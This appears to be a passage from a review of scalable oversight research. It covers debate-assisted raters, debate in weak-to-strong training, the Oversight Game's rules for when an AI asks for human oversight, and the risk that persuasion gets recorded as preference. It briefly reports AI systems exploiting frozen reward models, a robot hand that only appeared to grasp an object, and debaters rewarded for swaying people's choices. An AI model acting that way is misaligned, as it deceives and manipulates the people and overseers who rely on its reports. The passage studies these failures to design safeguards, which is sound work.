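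Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two AI analyses that argued for opposite verdicts. This simple form of debate, which included no replies, neither helped nor misled the raters, perhaps because they ignored it. Showing raters only the evidence produced significantly better ratings.

Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and a majority of evidence-assisted raters decided the rest. But in a later round, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

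A broader test gave weaker results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about general knowledge, long documents and whether someone was being deceptive. GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending some questions to unaided people raised this only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence was a poor predictor of which ones.

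On questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model got right, but the 5.3-point gain on questions it got wrong was not statistically significant. They had mostly learned to adopt the model's correct answers and were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

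Xu and colleagues also tried dividing questions into smaller ones and giving people the ones the model was unsure about. This helped with long stories and factual searches, but not with any of the three sets of questions about deception. They suspect that the smaller questions covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI was being deceptive. Leike and colleagues saw the same danger in an incomplete list of things to check.

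In these experiments, researchers could measure the help against correct answers. Preferences are different because, as Jain and colleagues point out, people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people prefer. An assistant that moves a rater towards its own answer may improve her judgement of a fact, but when the question is what she prefers, it may replace the information the developer wanted from her.

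### Debate as training material for a weaker model

Another experiment used debate to improve the labels from which a model learns. In weak-to-strong generalisation, developers train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and hope that it will surpass its teacher. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) added debates to the teacher's training:

1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debated whether a proposed answer was correct. Each argued for an assigned side.
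2. Four copies of the weaker Qwen-7B learned to judge answers from the debates and the true labels. Each copy saw different debates on the same questions.
3. The four copies judged new answers, and the strong model learned from the average of their judgements.

The results, in percentages of correct judgements, were:

| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels improved by debate | Strong model, true labels |
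|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 90.0 | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| Yes-or-no questions | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| Everyday reasoning | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| Human preferences | 48.8 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

The study measures how much of the gap between the weak model and training on true labels the method closes:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model's accuracy} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with true labels} - \text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

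For science questions, this is (92.6 − 90.0) / (93.4 − 90.0), or 76%, compared with 44% for ordinary weak labels. The figure for the human-preference dataset is similar, at 70%, but it means very little because even training on the true labels brought the model only to 50.8% accuracy, and guessing would give 50%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that debate helps a model learn preferences.

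Most of the improvement on factual questions also came from averaging the four weak models. With only one weak model, debate added at most 0.2 percentage points on any dataset. Debate may have helped largely because different debates led the four models to make different mistakes.

### When to ask for oversight

Debates and human choices take time, so a combined system needs a way to decide which actions deserve them. Assistants that ask clarifying questions face this problem when a request is vague. *The Oversight Game* addresses it for actions that might be unsafe, using the control layer described earlier. The layer and the human make their choices at the same moment:

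| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Layer acts | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Layer asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The human can allow, replace or stop the action |

The guarantee that the layer can't gain from more independence at the human's expense comes from splitting each player's expected payoff into the shared quantity, Φ, and a private term that the player's own strategy can't affect:

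$$V_{\text{layer}} = \Phi + U_{\text{layer}}, \qquad V_{\text{human}} = \Phi + U_{\text{human}}$$

If the layer gains by acting instead of asking, Φ must have risen, because the layer can't change its own private term. The human then gains as well, unless her private term falls. The theorem therefore also assumes that being asked less often never lowers her private term, which Overman and Bayati call the ask-burden assumption. This assumption could fail for a trainee who learns from every request. If Φ rises by 2 but she loses training worth 3, the layer gains and she ends up 1 worse off.

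In the experiments, both players had the same reward. Its main part was

$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{layer asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{human oversees}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. In the world with lava, λ was 50 and each of the other costs was 0.1. Asking and overseeing together cost 0.2, so a check that prevents an immediate danger is worthwhile when the chance of that danger exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Overman and Bayati also prove that if some pair of strategies is always safe, the safe pair with the least costly oversight is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the cost alone without giving up safety.

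In the test with software tools, the trained layer asked for oversight at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human chose to oversee 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. This shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but real people may be less consistent about when they oversee.

The guarantee becomes weak if the players' rewards differ even slightly. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ at every step, a change that benefits the layer can reduce the human's total discounted reward by as much as 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that is 40, almost as much as the penalty for entering lava. Actual losses may be much smaller than this upper limit.

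The Oversight Game doesn't learn what the human wants, because designers specify which actions are unsafe. Overman and Bayati consider it complementary to debate, which improves the quality of supervision, and to assistance games, in which the AI infers people's goals. A developer could combine all three by holding a debate whenever the layer asks and the human oversees, and by using the human's decisions to learn what she considers unsafe. But if the debate sometimes persuades her to allow an unsafe action, there may no longer be a pair of strategies that is always safe.

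### Persuasion recorded as preference

Any system that learns preferences from choices made after a debate needs an accurate model of how the debate affected those choices. In the patient example, the debater arguing for the stronger treatment might be so persuasive that half of patients choose it regardless of their values, while the others still follow their values 90% of the time.

| | Patients who value time choose the stronger treatment | Patients who value comfort choose it | Probability that a patient who chose it values time |
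|---|---|---|---|
| Informative debate | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Debate that sways half of patients | 95% | 55% | 63% |

An assistant that assumes the debate only informed her will be 90% sure that she values time in both cases. The error grows as the assistant watches more choices. After three similar decisions in favour of longer life, it would be 99.9% sure, but if the same patients are swayed every time, the correct probability is still 63%.

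The usual ways of measuring a judge's errors don't help here. Researchers could tell that manipulation affected verdicts in the detective stories because they knew who the culprit was, but a developer has no such record of a patient's real values. Even checking whether the assistant can predict her choices would be misleading, because if the debater could sway everyone, the assistant would predict every choice correctly even with no information about anyone's values.

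Combining the methods can also bring back the incentive to deceive that Laidlaw and colleagues expect assistance games to remove. If a debater's reward depends on a person's verdict, and that verdict expresses a preference, training rewards the debater for changing what the person chooses, whether or not the change is good for her. If developers then use her choices to compute the assistant's reward, the assistant also gains from influencing them.

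One proposed safeguard is to account for the person's state of mind when interpreting her feedback. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) analyse mathematically how a system could infer someone's values using a model of what she believes the AI has done. In the case of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, such a system could recognise that evaluators approved because they believed the grasp had succeeded. Lang and Forré also study when feedback leaves a person's values ambiguous, and propose using large pretrained models to model her beliefs, though these belief models need not be exact.

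Applying the same approach to the patient would require estimating how persuasive the debate was. An assistant that knew the debate had swayed half of patients would correctly arrive at 63%. If it assumed the debate had swayed only a tenth, it would arrive at 83%. A false belief about what an AI did can be checked against what happened, but it is harder to tell whether a patient who has come to value time more has made a mistake.

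Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback throughout training because, in earlier experiments, agents learned to exploit reward models that were no longer updated. New feedback can correct a reward model that predicts people's choices incorrectly, but it won't correct one that accurately predicts the choices of people whom the debaters keep persuading.

Other safeguards change what people see and when they decide. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which asking people to decide before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. Before the patient reads a debate about the treatments, a developer could ask how much nausea she would accept for another year of life. Asking her to choose a treatment then would be less useful, because her choice might rest on the false belief that the debate is meant to correct. If her later choice conflicts with her answer, the assistant could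 ask her why before treating either as her preference.

The debaters could also argue only about facts, such as how long each treatment prolongs life, and earn their reward only from verdicts on those facts. They would then have no direct incentive to change her values, though they might still use persuasive habits learned in factual debates. Showing her the evidence without a recommendation would further limit their influence on her values. Jain and colleagues tested that kind of display, but only on sentences that were either accurate or inaccurate, so their result doesn't establish that it protects preferences.

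An experiment could test these safeguards by giving participants known goals, as in the Minecraft study. Researchers could pay each participant according to a private list of what to value, let a persuasive debater try to influence her choices, and check whether an assistant could still recover the list. A good result would be encouraging but limited, since people may hold more firmly to a goal they are paid to pursue than to values they are still working out.
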